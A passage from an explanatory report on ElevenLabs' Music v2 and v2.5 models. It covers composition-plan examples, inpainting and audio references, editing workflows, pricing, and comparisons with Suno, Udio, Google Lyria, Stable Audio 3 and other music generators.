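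These limits conflict with the five-minute maximum that The Decoder reported at launch and that ElevenLabs still gives on its overview page. Ten minutes is almost certainly the current maximum. The composition-plan guide, the product guide and the API reference all give it, and the API reference already did when v1 was the only model. Scenario's *ElevenLabs Models*, from September 2026, also lists Music v2.5 at 3 to 600 seconds. The five-minute figure may come from an older limit, since documentation from the software developer Glitch9 has similar API wording with a maximum of 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes).

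Companies that host the model can set tighter limits. In June, Scenario limited a song made from a single prompt to three minutes. It limited a plan to 20 sections, each with up to ten positive and ten negative styles. Its default context adherence was medium instead of high, so a plan that leaves the setting blank could sound different there.

### From opera to heavy metal and back

None of the sample plans in *Composition plans* or *Music inpainting* makes the switch from opera to metal and back that ElevenLabs claimed at launch, but the documented fields are enough to write one:

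```json
{
  "chunks": [
    {
      "text": "[Aria]\nLa notte scende sul mare\nE il vento chiama il tuo nome",
      "duration_ms": 24000,
      "positive_styles": [
        "dramatic Italian opera", "soprano with full vibrato",
        "string orchestra", "timpani", "concert hall reverb",
        "80 BPM", "4/4 time", "D minor"
      ],
      "negative_styles": ["spoken word", "lo-fi"],
      "context_adherence": "high"
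    },
    {
      "text": "[Metal]\n{sudden full-band entry}\nBreak the water, break the chain\nI will call you through the rain",
      "duration_ms": 24000,
      "positive_styles": [
        "heavy metal", "distorted palm-muted guitars",
        "double-kick drums", "aggressive male vocals",
        "dry, close recording", "160 BPM", "4/4 time", "D minor"
      ],
      "negative_styles": ["orchestra", "operatic vocals", "gentle"],
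      "context_adherence": "low"
    },
    {
      "text": "[Aria]\nLa notte lascia il mare\nE il vento porta il tuo nome",
      "duration_ms": 24000,
      "positive_styles": [
        "dramatic Italian opera", "soprano with full vibrato",
        "string orchestra", "timpani", "concert hall reverb",
        "80 BPM", "4/4 time", "D minor"
      ],
      "negative_styles": ["electric guitar", "drum kit", "screaming"],
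      "context_adherence": "medium"
    }
  ]
}
```

The section lengths follow from the tempo. At 80 beats a minute with four beats to the bar, a bar lasts three seconds, so each aria has eight bars. The metal section is twice as fast and has sixteen. If the model holds the tempo, as ElevenLabs says it does, both changes fall between bars. ElevenLabs' pop sample also fits the bar lines, since 16 seconds at 120 beats a minute is eight bars. Doubling the tempo keeps the old pulse audible within the new one, and staying in D minor lets the two genres share a set of notes.

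The opening aria needs the most care because, according to ElevenLabs, the first chunk's styles set the tone and genre of the whole song. ElevenLabs recommends at least six or seven styles in early chunks until the direction is clear. Since this song starts as opera, the model might just add guitars to the opera if the metal chunk's only style were "heavy metal". The metal chunk therefore has its own full list of styles and excludes the orchestra.

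The opening aria also doesn't list electric guitar as a negative style, although an opera wouldn't have one. ElevenLabs doesn't say whether negative styles carry over to later chunks. They probably don't, because ElevenLabs' pop sample repeats "a cappella" as a negative style in four chunks but gives the tempo and key only once. Still, it is safer not to exclude the guitar at the start, because the song needs it 24 seconds later.

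High context adherence in a metal section would make the model try to keep it consistent with an aria on either side. This would probably produce a gradual change, or metal with orchestral colouring, which some users will want. Low adherence allows an abrupt change, but also makes the model less likely to keep the same key or melodic style.

The closing aria's only neighbour is the metal section, so high adherence could carry the distorted guitars into it. Medium adherence weakens that influence, while the repeated styles and the influence of the first chunk both favour opera. The setting covers all neighbours together, so a user can't tell the model to follow the opening aria and ignore the metal. Both arias have the same section name in case Music v2 treats repeated labels as the piano system does, but ElevenLabs doesn't document any such effect. Bringing back the opening melody reliably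 would take a conditioning reference to stored audio.

Scenario advises against songs like this, telling users to keep to one genre per song and vary the structure and dynamics instead. It warns that combining low adherence with contrasting styles gives incoherent results, which contradicts ElevenLabs' claim. Neither company has published a test of the setting, but Scenario offers the model to its own customers and has little reason to understate what the model can do. Anyone trying this plan should probably also generate a version with the metal chunk set to medium.

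The comparison is fairer if both versions use the same seed, the number that fixes a generation's random starting point. Scenario says the same seed and settings reproduce a track exactly, but ElevenLabs promised only more consistent results in its pre-v2 API reference.

A user can request the same song with a prompt that describes it in order, starting with Italian opera, cutting to heavy metal after eight bars, then returning to the opera. In *Best practices*, ElevenLabs recommends this approach and says a track can move coherently between production eras, such as 1950s rock and roll and 1990s jungle. The user can then check whether the metal has its own chunk in the generated plan.

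### Fast rap

Lyrics for fast rap need enough words to fill the section's length. The first verse of ElevenLabs' pop sample has 31 words in 16 seconds, or 1.9 words a second, which is about 2.5 syllables a second. Rap at eight syllables a second, with words of the same average length, would need about 6.2 words a second, or about 99 words in the same 16 seconds.

A chunk's length is its number of words divided by the intended speed. A 150-word verse at six words a second takes 25 seconds, so its duration is 25,000 milliseconds. The styles can then include "fast rap" and "rapid-fire delivery", with "singing" and "slow" as negative styles.

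The character limits don't stop developers from writing more words than fit in a chunk. A three-second chunk accepts as many characters as a two-minute one, enough for about a thousand English words. ElevenLabs doesn't publish a maximum singing speed or say what the model does with words that don't fit. Because the chunk's length is fixed, the model can only rush the words or leave some out. Developers can request word-level timestamps with the audio, which show how fast the words were sung.

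Other systems choose the timing automatically. SegTune uses a language model to predict when each line should start, based on the lyrics and style prompts. The model was trained on more than 100,000 sets of timed lyrics. One version of SegTune got 14.5% of speech sounds wrong, compared with 27% to 49% for four earlier systems. Further training on preferred songs raised SegTune's error rate to 18.5%. Better timing may have contributed to SegTune's lower error rates, but the systems also differed in other ways, including their training data.

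### Sound effects and voice-overs

ElevenLabs says users can request sound effects the same way they request instruments. One sample prompt describes a thunderstorm in 6/8 time, with thunder on the downbeat, rain on the offbeats and lightning in place of crash cymbals. In a plan, a single event such as `{thunderclap}` fits best between two lines of lyrics, while rain that lasts through the section belongs in the positive styles. An inline direction can't be given a start time, so to place thunder at exactly 40 seconds, a user could end one chunk there and start the next with the effect, although the model might still play it slightly late.

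To add a spoken voice-over, the user enters the script in the text field, where lyrics would normally go, and uses the styles to specify speech. ElevenLabs' sample advert has five seconds of instrumental pop, a ten-second voice-over and a five-second ending. The voice-over chunk lists "spoken voiceover", "confident male voice" and "background music" as styles to include, and "singing" as one to exclude. Its script is nine words long, while ten seconds is enough for 25 words at an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute.

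A prompt can do the same with less control. For a mascara advert, ElevenLabs describes the product and mood, asks for "voiceover only", and supplies the opening line of the script and a closing mention of the brand. The model writes the rest. A user can also specify in a prompt when singing starts, for example at 15 seconds. To do this in a plan, the user would start with a 15-second chunk that has no lyrics and "vocals" as a negative style.

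### Lyrics in other languages

ElevenLabs allows lyrics in any language but requires styles in English. The two arias above, for example, have Italian lyrics and English descriptions of the voice and orchestra. The pre-v2 API reference only recommended English styles "for best result". In ElevenLabs' interface, users can change the language of a generated song with a follow-up instruction such as "make it Japanese".

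The model can mispronounce lyrics even in a language it accepts. Yuji Nishimura of the Japanese IT company Classmethod tried Japanese lyrics on 17 June 2026, two days after v2 reached the API. Nishimura (2026) reports in *I Tried Out the New Ability to Generate Audio Data* that the model accepted them without an error but misread some kanji. Many of these characters have several pronunciations, and the right one depends on the word. The characters for "today", for example, can be read as *kyō* or *konnichi*. Nishimura suggests rewriting troublesome words in hiragana, a script that spells out the sounds.

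Nishimura also advises against putting too many lyrics in a chunk. The test song had only two short lines in an eight-second verse and three in an eleven-second chorus. Its styles included "natural Japanese pronunciation" and excluded "rushed syllables". Nishimura found parts of the result dubious but liked it overall.

### Classmethod's timing results and known failures

Nishimura used composition plans to make a city-pop instrumental, a J-pop song and an orchestral piece in the style of a fantasy game. ElevenLabs' software wrote the plan for the instrumental from a prompt that asked for ten seconds of music. Nishimura used AI to write the plan for the J-pop song.

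| Piece | Chunks | Length in the plan | Length of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| City pop | 3 | 10.5 seconds | 10.512 seconds |
| J-pop song | 5 | 32 seconds | 32.040 seconds |
| Orchestral piece | 5 | 45 seconds | 45.024 seconds |

All three files matched their planned lengths to within 40 milliseconds. MP3 files at this sampling rate consist of 24-millisecond frames, so the format may account for most or all of the difference. The city-pop plan had a larger error, as it was half a second longer than the prompt had requested. For a fixed advertising slot, adding up the chunk lengths before generating the audio would catch such an error.

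This is good evidence that v2 keeps to the total length of a plan. Nishimura reported only the length of each complete file, so the test doesn't establish that each section starts on time. It also can't show how often the model fails to follow a style or gets a word wrong, because one person made one version of each piece.

Scenario also warns that later sections can drift from the song's original style, so it recommends describing the main style again in every section. ElevenLabs' samples instead rely on the first chunk to set the style. Scenario's advice is the safer choice for a long song, since repeating the genre and voice takes little effort.

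Scenario reports that generation also sometimes fails when a plan relies on near-silence, such as very low drones, long pauses or a section that fades to nothing. It advises users to put real musical material in every section. A soft piano chord is therefore a safer request than several seconds of silence for a quiet moment before a chorus.

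## Regenerating, extending and imitating existing audio

Inpainting regenerates one stretch of a recording and keeps the rest. The word comes from art restoration, where conservators repaint damaged patches to match the surrounding paint. In audio, a program masks the unwanted stretch, and a model generates new sound for it from the prompt and the music on either side. The same method extends a song if the masked stretch lies beyond the end of the recording.

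### How a model fills a gap

ElevenLabs hasn't disclosed how its inpainting works. When ElevenLabs announced an inpainting API for Music v1, it said only that the feature builds on its generative audio models. Stable Audio 3 also inpaints instrumental music and sound effects, and Evans and colleagues describe its method in full.

The program compresses the recording into latents and gives each step $i$ a mask value $m_i$, which is 1 for music to keep and 0 for music to generate. It then multiplies the latents by the mask. In a one-minute track with the last ten seconds masked, about 538 steps keep their 256 numbers and about 108 become zeros. The program appends the mask value to each step as a 257th number, which marks the zeros as a gap. At every layer, a small extra network converts these 257 numbers and adds the result to the main network's values for the same step. Generation still starts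 from noise, but the network has the clean surrounding music available throughout.

Training for this needs no special data, because the program can hide part of any song and have the model fill it in. Evans and colleagues masked the whole song in 80% of the training examples, which is ordinary generation. They masked between one and ten separate stretches in another 10%, and everything after the opening in the last 10%. One model therefore learned to generate, repair and continue music.

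The loss is the squared error in the estimated velocity, as in ordinary flow matching, but with separate averages for the two kinds of step. With $e_i$ for the error at step $i$, and $N_0$ and $N_1$ for the number of masked and kept steps:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{i:\,m_i=0}\|e_i\|^2+\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i:\,m_i=1}\|e_i\|^2$$

A ten-second gap takes up less than 6% of a three-minute song, so it would have little effect on a single average over the whole song. Averaging the gap and the kept music separately gives them equal weight.

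Other systems inpaint with a model that was not trained for the task. *Token-Based Audio Inpainting via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) distinguishes methods that force the new audio to fit its context during generation from methods that include masked audio in training. The first kind works with existing models but can leave audible joins. *Make-An-Audio* (2023) describes a simple version of the first kind, which adds noise to the original recording and has the model remove it. The model sees only a noisy copy of the context, so the new audio may not match at the edges. *Make-An-Audio* therefore trains its own model on masked audio.

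A model can fill a gap of a tenth of a second by continuing the notes already sounding, but filling ten seconds is harder because it has to compose new music. *Diffusion-Based Audio Inpainting* (2023) concludes that large gaps require either a high-level understanding of musical structure or a signal to guide the model. *Music Inpainting With Similarity-Guided Latent Diffusion* (Turland, Moliner and Välimäki, 2026) describes a program that gets this signal by searching the rest of the track for passages whose surroundings resemble those of the gap, such as the end of the first chorus when the end of the second is missing. Listeners found the results more plausible than those of earlier diffusion methods, and the method still worked when the retrieved passage was a poor match.

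### Keeping slices of a stored song

With Music v2 and v2.5, a developer edits a song by writing a new composition plan that refers to the old recording. The plan can contain two types of chunk. A generation chunk contains the usual text, length and styles for new music. An audio reference chunk specifies a stored song with a start and end time, and ElevenLabs inserts that section unchanged.

ElevenLabs has to have a song in storage before a developer can edit it. To store a track as it is generated, the developer has to include that setting in the request, and ElevenLabs returns an ID. Any other recording has to be uploaded, which costs the same as generating a song, according to ElevenLabs' *Upload Music*. ElevenLabs checks every upload for copyright infringement and still charges half the price if it detects copyrighted content. The user also has to hold the necessary rights in the recording.

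ElevenLabs can also analyse the upload and return, on request, a composition plan for the song, the time of each sung word, and a rough outline of the waveform. The developer should name v2 or v2.5 when asking for the plan, because the older on/off setting returns it in the v1 format. The word times are useful for choosing where to cut. The waveform outline has only four values a second, too few to find the start of a beat.

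Audio reference chunks can be as short as 50 milliseconds, but a generation chunk must last at least three seconds, which makes it awkward to correct a single word. If the singer misreads a kanji at 41 seconds, a kind of error that Nishimura found in Japanese lyrics, the developer could keep the first 40 seconds, generate 40 to 43 with the word spelled out in hiragana, and keep the rest. The new chunk's text has to include all the words sung in those three seconds, and the cuts should fall between words.

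In Music v1, a section of a plan could specify a range of a stored song and list smaller ranges to exclude, according to ElevenLabs' *Compose music with details*. In v2, each kept or new stretch is instead a separate chunk in the plan, so the chunks appear in the same order as in the finished song. Each audio reference has its own source, so one plan can also combine slices of several songs, with newly generated music between them.

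Chunks divide a song only by time. A developer can replace everything between 40 and 43 seconds, but a v2 plan has no field for replacing the vocals while keeping the accompaniment. *SongEditor* (2024) describes a research system that can regenerate whole sections and can also change the vocals or the accompaniment separately.

### Replacing an outro

ElevenLabs demonstrates a simple edit on a one-minute film trailer. The original has a 15-second intro, a 20-second build, a 15-second bridge and a 10-second outro. To change the closing words, the developer keeps seconds 0 to 50 as a single slice, since the three sections in it don't need separate chunks, and generates a new outro. A plan for this kind of edit could look like this:

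```json
{
  "chunks": [
    {
      "song_id": "ID_OF_STORED_TRAILER",
      "range": { "start_ms": 0, "end_ms": 50000 }
    },
    {
      "text": "[Outro]\nThis winter, the silence ends",
      "positive_styles": [
        "deep narration", "full orchestra",
        "epic finale", "long final chord"
      ],
      "negative_styles": ["fade out"],
      "duration_ms": 10000,
      "context_adherence": "high"
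    }
  ]
}
```

The result is again 60 seconds long, with one join at 50 seconds. High context adherence helps the new outro continue from the bridge. The new outro doesn't have to be the same length as the old one, because no music follows it. A 14-second outro would make the trailer 64 seconds long.

Extending a song works the same way. In another example, ElevenLabs takes a 60-second techno track, keeps seconds 10 to 50, and generates 30 seconds of new music on each side to make a 100-second track. Dropping the first and last ten seconds probably helps because the original's opening or ending might sound odd in the middle of a longer track. The new intro has to lead into existing music, so the model must take account of what comes after a chunk as well as before it.

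### Building a loop

A loop is a short piece of music that repeats without an audible break, as in a game menu or behind a podcast introduction. ElevenLabs starts with ten seconds of acoustic guitar and takes the five seconds between 3 and 8. The plan uses that slice twice, with three seconds of new music in between:

| Time in the new file | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 seconds | Seconds 3 to 8 of the original |
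| 5 to 8 seconds | New music, which ElevenLabs calls "glue" |
| 8 to 13 seconds | Seconds 3 to 8 of the original again |

The glue has to continue from the end of the slice and lead back to its beginning. ElevenLabs presents the 13-second result as a seamless loop, but a player that repeats the whole file would jump from the end of the slice straight to its start, with no glue in between. Trimming the file to its first eight seconds, one slice and one stretch of glue, makes it repeat smoothly. The second copy of the slice is still needed during generation because it gives the model something to lead into.

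The loop also needs a whole number of bars, or the beat will fall out of time at each repeat. ElevenLabs' example doesn't set a tempo, but "120 BPM" would be a sensible style to add to the original, because eight seconds at that tempo contain 16 beats, or four bars of 4/4. At 100 BPM, eight seconds contain 13⅓ beats, and the glue would have to be 4.6 seconds long to complete a fourth bar.

### Guiding new music with a reference

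A conditioning reference also points to a slice of stored audio, but that slice doesn't appear in the new song. The developer attaches the reference to a generation chunk, and the model makes new audio that stays close to what ElevenLabs calls the slice's "musical characteristics". The company doesn't define the phrase, so it is unclear how far it covers melody or the singer's voice as well as genre and instruments.

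| | Audio reference chunk | Conditioning reference |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The stored audio, unchanged | New audio that resembles it |
| Words | Those in the original | Those in the new chunk's text |
| Maximum slice | No separate limit given | 30 seconds |
| Strength setting | None | Low, medium, high or xhigh |

The condition strength determines how closely the new chunk follows the reference. Medium is the default, and ElevenLabs uses high in its own examples. ElevenLabs doesn't describe the four levels individually or give any measurements of how they differ, so users will have to find the right level by listening. Low is a reasonable starting point for a new song in a similar mood, and xhigh for the same passage with a few words changed.

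Condition strength is separate from context adherence, which affects how closely a chunk matches its neighbours in the new song. To make a late chorus resemble the first one but differ from the quiet bridge before it, a developer could combine high condition strength with low context adherence.

The song that moves from opera to metal and back can use either kind of reference. After generating and storing all 72 seconds, the developer could keep the first 48 and then insert the opening aria, seconds 0 to 24, as an unchanged slice. This would repeat the melody exactly, but it would also repeat the words and cut straight from one fixed recording to another. Alternatively, the developer could generate a new closing aria with seconds 0 to 24 as its conditioning reference. This allows new words and might smooth the change from metal, but it could also alter the melody.

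A reference can also shape a whole new song. In ElevenLabs' example, the first ten seconds of an old pop song are the reference for a new 30-second verse, which is followed by a 30-second chorus with no reference. The first chunk influences all later ones, so the chorus should also take on some of the reference's character.

Turland and colleagues' results suggest another use for these references. Their program finds a similar passage to guide a repair, and a developer replacing a damaged second chorus can likewise use the first chorus as the conditioning reference. But the program chooses the passage automatically, and Music v2 may use its references in a completely different way.

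For closer or more consistent imitation, developers can train a customised version of the model using Music Finetunes, which ElevenLabs added to its API in July 2026. They can supply up to 50 audio files and a main genre, then use the resulting finetune in any later request. This makes more sense for a game studio that wants dozens of tracks in its own style than for a single song, which suits a conditioning reference because that needs no training.

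### Composer: the same edits without code

Composer lets users edit a track section by section inside ElevenMusic. They can start with lyrics, an existing track, a prompt or a blank page, according to ElevenLabs' *Composer*. Each section has its own style, tempo, energy, instruments, key and length. A user can, for example, rewrite a line in the second verse and regenerate only that verse, and ElevenLabs says the rest of the track stays unchanged.

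According to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs adds section-by-section song editing to ElevenMusic*, Composer is an editor built around the model's existing ability to regenerate sections. Under v1, people who don't program could already use ElevenLabs' web editor to regenerate a section without redoing the whole track.

Comparing several takes of a section is useful because each take is partly random. If half of all takes joined well with the rest of the song, at least one of four independent takes would do so about 94% of the time.

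ElevenLabs hasn't said how Composer turns a user's edits into instructions for the model. Some edits affect more than one setting. For example, slowing an eight-bar bridge from 120 to 100 beats a minute lengthens it from 16 to 19.2 seconds, so everything after it has to start later. A developer making the same change through the API would have to work out the new length and enter it in the plan.

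### From enterprise customers to ordinary subscribers

Most developers couldn't use inpainting on Music v1. Under ElevenLabs' *Eleven Music v1 Terms* (2025), customers on any plan they could buy online, from Free to Business, could not use the inpainting API or upload songs for it. Other functions, such as splitting a song into vocals and instruments, were available through the API from the Starter plan up. An earlier version of ElevenLabs' *Upload Music* limited uploads to enterprise clients with access to the feature.

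ElevenLabs' current *Music Terms* (2026), dated 9 October, no longer mention this restriction. They replace the separate inpainting rows with a single row for API access, marked no for Free and yes for Starter and all higher plans. A Starter subscriber can therefore probably store, upload and edit songs through the API, although ElevenLabs doesn't state this outright. ElevenLabs' *ElevenAPI Terms* (2026) also make availability depend on the customer's plan, entitlements and region, so a short edit is worth trying before building a product around the feature.

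### Where edits go wrong

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of inpainting in Music v2 or v2.5. ElevenLabs gives no figures for audible joins or changes in voice or tempo, and Nishimura's timing tests used only newly generated music. The best available inpainting measurements are for Stable Audio 3.

Evans and colleagues used 424 instrumental tracks, each two minutes long. In one test they regenerated a random stretch covering 2% to 20% of the track. In another they kept only the first 5 to 24 seconds and had the model continue to the end. They measured how much the generated music as a group differed from real music (lower is better) and how similar each new passage was to the one it replaced.

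| Model and edit | Distance from real music, new part | Distance from real music, whole track | Similarity to the replaced part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, one gap | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.875 |
| Medium, continuation | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.653 |
| Small, one gap | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.833 |
| Small, continuation | 0.130 | 0.121 | 0.649 |

Continuations did much worse than repairs. A repair has to connect to the music on both sides, while a continuation has no fixed point to reach. The continuations were further from real music, which suggests that their quality dropped. They were also less similar to the original, but that isn't a fault in itself, because a song can continue well in many ways. Replacing the trailer's outro is also a continuation, but an easier one, because the model has 50 seconds of music to follow and only ten to write. Filling two separate gaps worked about as well as filling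 one.

Evans and colleagues also report that the small model's joins were less smooth. They noticed this in informal listening and cite the model's scores as support, since these are worse for the whole track than for the new part alone. The scores are weak evidence, because the medium model's whole-track score is worse by about the same proportion. A listening test focused on the joins would be a better way to check.

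Stable Audio 3 doesn't sing, so these results don't measure how often a singer's voice changes after an edit. The risk is probably highest when the neighbouring music has no singing, as when a new first verse goes between an instrumental intro and a guitar solo. A conditioning reference to another verse by the same singer might help.

Tempo errors matter most when a new section sits between two kept slices. If the model plays a 16-second section 2% too fast in a song at 120 beats a minute, it will be about two thirds of a beat ahead by the end, and the listener will hear the beat shift when the original returns. Setting the tempo in the section's styles and placing both cuts on bar lines should reduce the risk. Strict section lengths don't prevent this error, because they fix the section's duration, not its number of beats.

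## Prices and competing music generators

If the beat shifts where two sections join, the user has to regenerate a section, and ElevenLabs charges for each attempt. When it launched Music v2 in May 2026, ElevenLabs cut prices for both v1 and v2 by up to 50% in the API and up to 40% for ElevenCreative customers who buy their plans online. The launch post doesn't list the old or new rates, but The Decoder reported an API price of $0.15 a minute, which implies an earlier price of up to $0.30.

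The API rate was still $0.15 in mid-November, according to ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs*. ElevenLabs lists one music price for all models, so v2.5 appears to cost the same as v2.

### The cost of a song and of ten attempts

At $0.15 a minute before tax, a three-minute song costs $0.45, and ten attempts at it cost $4.50. A 30-second advert track costs 7.5 cents, or 75 cents for ten attempts.

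Customers can pay as they go or buy a monthly plan that includes some music:

| Plan | Price a month | API music included | Three-minute songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 3 minutes | 1 |
| Starter | $6 | 40 minutes | 13 |
| Creator | $22 | 147 minutes | 49 |
| Pro | $99 | 660 minutes | 220 |
| Scale | $299 | 1,993 minutes | 664 |
| Business | $990 | 6,600 minutes | 2,200 |

Every paid plan works out to $0.15 per minute of music, so the larger plans bring no discount. The only savings are in the first month, when Starter costs $1 and Creator $11. The free plan's three minutes may not be usable through the API, because ElevenLabs' product guide says the music API is only for paying customers.

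Music also uses the same allowance as the company's other products. A Starter customer can use it to make either 40 minutes of music or about 75 minutes of speech with the newest voice model. Training a finetune costs $1.50, the same as ten minutes of music, so a game studio that wants a consistent style will spend far more on tracks than on training.

### Whether kept audio costs money again

ElevenLabs doesn't say in its inpainting guide or on its pricing page whether it charges for the whole edited track or only for the new section. The difference is large. For a three-minute song with one bad ten-second passage, the two possibilities are:

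| | Charge for new audio only | Charge for the whole track |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $0.025 | $0.45 |
| Ten attempts | $0.25 | $4.50 |
| Ten attempts on an uploaded recording | $0.70 | $4.95 |

The last row includes $0.45 for the upload.

The little evidence available suggests that ElevenLabs charges for the whole track when a user makes an edit. It tells ElevenCreative users that the cost depends on the length of the track and the number of variants, and it describes the result of an edit as a new version of the song. But the statement about cost may refer only to new songs. ElevenCreative users can see the cost of the next generation by holding the pointer over their remaining credits. A developer can make one short edit and compare the credit balance before and after.

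If ElevenLabs charges for the whole track, a developer can reduce the cost by sending less of it. The plan could keep 15 seconds of music on each side of the bad passage, and the resulting 40-second file would cost at most $0.10. ElevenLabs inserts kept audio unchanged, so the developer could then line up the matching parts in an audio editor and paste the repair into the full song. However, the model would have less of the song to work from, which matters more when replacing a chorus than when fixing a misread word.

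### Cheaper songs in the ElevenMusic app

ElevenMusic users pay by the track instead of by the minute. The free plan allows five tracks a day and the Pro plan 400 a month, according to ElevenLabs' *Do I need to pay to use ElevenMusic?*. Pro costs $9.99 a month, according to White, so a subscriber who uses the whole allowance pays about 2.5 cents a track. At that rate, ten attempts at a song cost about 25 cents, compared with $4.50 for a three-minute song through the API.

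The app's Pro plan becomes cheaper than the API at 23 three-minute tracks a month. ElevenLabs can price it this way because few subscribers will make 400 tracks every month. Pro also includes ten lossless WAV downloads a month and stems, which are separate recordings of the vocals, drums and other parts of a song. But the app has its own subscription and usage rights, so a brand can't simply switch from the API to save money.

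ElevenCreative customers pay with the credits in their ElevenLabs plan. In August, ElevenLabs listed the free plan as including about 11 minutes of music a month, or three to five tracks, for personal use only. ElevenCreative is therefore better for trying Music v2 with longer pieces for free, while the app is better for trying many short ideas.

### Suno before and after September 2026

Suno is the main competitor. It released its v5 model in September 2025. Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies, says v5 has better song structure and retains voices and instruments from one generation to the next. Suno released a newer model, v5.5, on 26 March 2026 (Suno, *Introducing v5.5*, 2026), before ElevenLabs released Music v2. With v5.5, users can add their own singing voice to a song or train a custom version of the model on at least six of their own tracks.

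Since June 2025, Suno has also let paying subscribers reorder, rewrite and remake a track section by section, and split it into eight stems. The improved inpainting in Music v2 in May 2026 therefore brought ElevenLabs closer to section editing that Suno already offered. The bigger difference was that developers could build the ElevenLabs version into other products.

Suno's *Start making music for free* lists the company's prices in June 2026. Free users got 50 credits a day, enough for ten songs, on an older model. Pro cost $10 a month, or $8 with yearly billing, for up to 500 songs, which came to two cents a song at the monthly rate if all were used. Premier cost $30 a month, or $24 with yearly billing, for up to 2,000 songs and access to Suno Studio, a browser-based production program.

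On 3 September, Suno began to limit song downloads. Free users now get seven in total, Pro subscribers 20 a month and Premier subscribers 60 a month, according to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*. The limits also apply to songs people made before that date. A song and all its stems count as one download, and downloading the same song again doesn't count. Unused monthly downloads don't carry over. Premier subscribers can still download without limit from Suno Studio, and listening and sharing on Suno remain unlimited for everyone. The company presents the caps as a way to stop people from exporting music in bulk.

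For anyone who needs the files, the cost per download now matters more than the cost per generation. At monthly prices, Suno's Pro and Premier plans both cost $0.50 a download if the subscriber uses the full allowance. Suno also sells extra downloads, but Mubert, a competing music generator, found no published price for them in October.

These prices favour ElevenLabs for short tracks and Suno for long ones. If a user makes $n$ attempts at a track of $L$ minutes and keeps one, the API is cheaper when

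$$0.15\,nL<0.50,\quad\text{so}\quad nL<3\tfrac{1}{3}\ \text{minutes.}$$

A 30-second advert stays below that total for up to six attempts, while a three-minute song exceeds it on the second attempt. Someone who keeps 20 three-minute songs a month, each after ten attempts, would pay $90 through the API or $10 for Suno Pro, which allows up to 25 generations per download. ElevenMusic Pro would also cover those 200 tracks for $9.99, though only ten could be downloaded as WAV files.

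Suno launched v6 on 9 September, six days after the limits took effect. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) describes three models. The main one, v6, is meant to make predictable, polished songs, while v6-wild gives more varied and surprising results. Both require a paid plan. The third, v6-mini, is faster and available to everyone. According to Suno's *How long will my song be?*, all three can make up to eight minutes of music in one go.

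Suno users can now request an edit in ordinary words. Shulman's examples include having a gospel choir sing the chorus, changing "love" to "light" in one line, and combining the vocals of one song with the drums of another. Users can also start a song from an image or a video. A Music v2 composition plan can't replace less than three seconds or take only the drums from a stored song, but it sets the exact length of each section, which matters more for an advert than for a pop song.

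Suno is retiring all its earlier models as v6 rolls out. Old songs stay in users' libraries, but new edits to them run on v6, and Suno warns that the edits may sound different. But ElevenLabs kept v2 available after v2.5 came out.

### Google, Udio and the models people can run themselves

In March 2026, Google added its music model Lyria 3 Pro to the Gemini app for adults in eight languages. Users can make longer tracks and ask for an intro, verse, chorus or bridge in the prompt, according to Google's *Create longer musical tracks in Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro* (2026). Google also runs ProducerAI, a music-making site with free and paid plans. Users there can control the tempo and the timing of lyrics, and invent instruments and effects by describing them in writing, according to Roman's *ProducerAI* (2026). Developers can use preview versions of Lyria 3 Pro and Lyria 3 Clip with a Google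 API key, according to documentation from TanStack, a maker of web development tools.

Udio had section regeneration from the start of its paid plans. Udio's *Introducing Subscriptions and Inpainting* set the price at $10 a month for 1,200 clips of about 30 seconds, enough for 200 three-minute songs at five cents each. Toolradar, a software comparison site, still listed Udio's starting price as $10 a month in November 2026. Sacra's *$147M/year GarageBand for AI music production* (2025) reports that Udio ended users' ownership of the songs they make when it settled a lawsuit with Universal in October 2025.

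Stable Audio 3, which came out in May 2026, is a reasonable choice for background music without singing. WaveSpeedAI, which resells access to models, charges a fixed $0.0442 per edit, however long the edited section is, according to its *Stability AI Stable Audio 3 Audio Inpainting*. The same money buys almost 18 seconds of music from ElevenLabs. Edits shorter than that are cheaper with ElevenLabs if it charges only for new audio. If it charges for a whole three-minute track, Stable Audio 3 costs about a tenth as much.

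The music generator from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, makes full songs with vocals. Cloudflare's *MiniMax Music 2.6* documents a simple API for the older 2.6 model. Developers send a description of up to 2,000 characters and lyrics of up to 3,500, and can ask for an instrumental or have the model write the lyrics. The API has no fields for section lengths, edits, tempo or key, so developers apparently have to request tempo and key in the description. The API is enough for an app that turns a sentence into a song, but not for one that has to match music to a 30-second film.

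Developers with suitable hardware can avoid per-song fees by downloading a model such as ACE-Step 1.5. It needs one second to generate a four-minute track, which would cost less than a tenth of a cent on a chip rented for $2 an hour. Most of the expense is in setting up the system and keeping it running. A company that makes 100 three-minute songs a month pays ElevenLabs $45, which wouldn't cover an hour of many engineers' time. At 100,000 songs a month, the list price is $45,000, and running a model in-house becomes much more attractive.

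The table compares the products at the dates given. A dash means that reliable information is lacking.

| Product | Longest song | Section editing | Separate instrument tracks | API | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Music v2 and v2.5 (November 2026) | 10 minutes in the documentation, 5 on the pricing page | Yes | Yes | Yes | $0.15 a minute by API; app free or $9.99 a month |
| Suno v5.5 (June 2026) | 8 minutes | Yes | Yes | No | Free, $10 or $30 a month |
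| Suno v6 (September 2026) | 8 minutes | Yes, in plain language | Yes | No official API as of July | Free or paid plans, with download limits |
| Udio (November 2026) | – | Yes | – | – | From $10 a month |
| Google Lyria 3 Pro (March 2026) | Full-length songs | – | – | Preview | – |
| Stable Audio 3 (2026) | More than 6 minutes, no singing | Yes | – | Yes, through a reseller | $0.0442 per edit from the reseller |
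| MiniMax Music 2.6 (2026) | Full-length songs | Not in Cloudflare's API | Not in Cloudflare's API | Yes | – |
| ACE-Step 1.5 (2026) | At least 4 minutes | Yes | – | Users run it themselves | No fee per song |

Few of these features are unique to ElevenLabs. Unlike Suno, though, it lets developers combine singing, section lengths set in milliseconds and edits to stored audio through an official API.

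### Selling to songwriters and selling to companies

Suno earns its money mainly from people who make songs. It had no official public API in July 2026, when its chief product officer, Jack Brody, invited developers to apply for early access to a possible one. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno explores developer API* reports that Suno planned to start with a small group of selected partners. Until such an API opens, developers of video-editing apps and games can't officially use Suno to generate music for their users.

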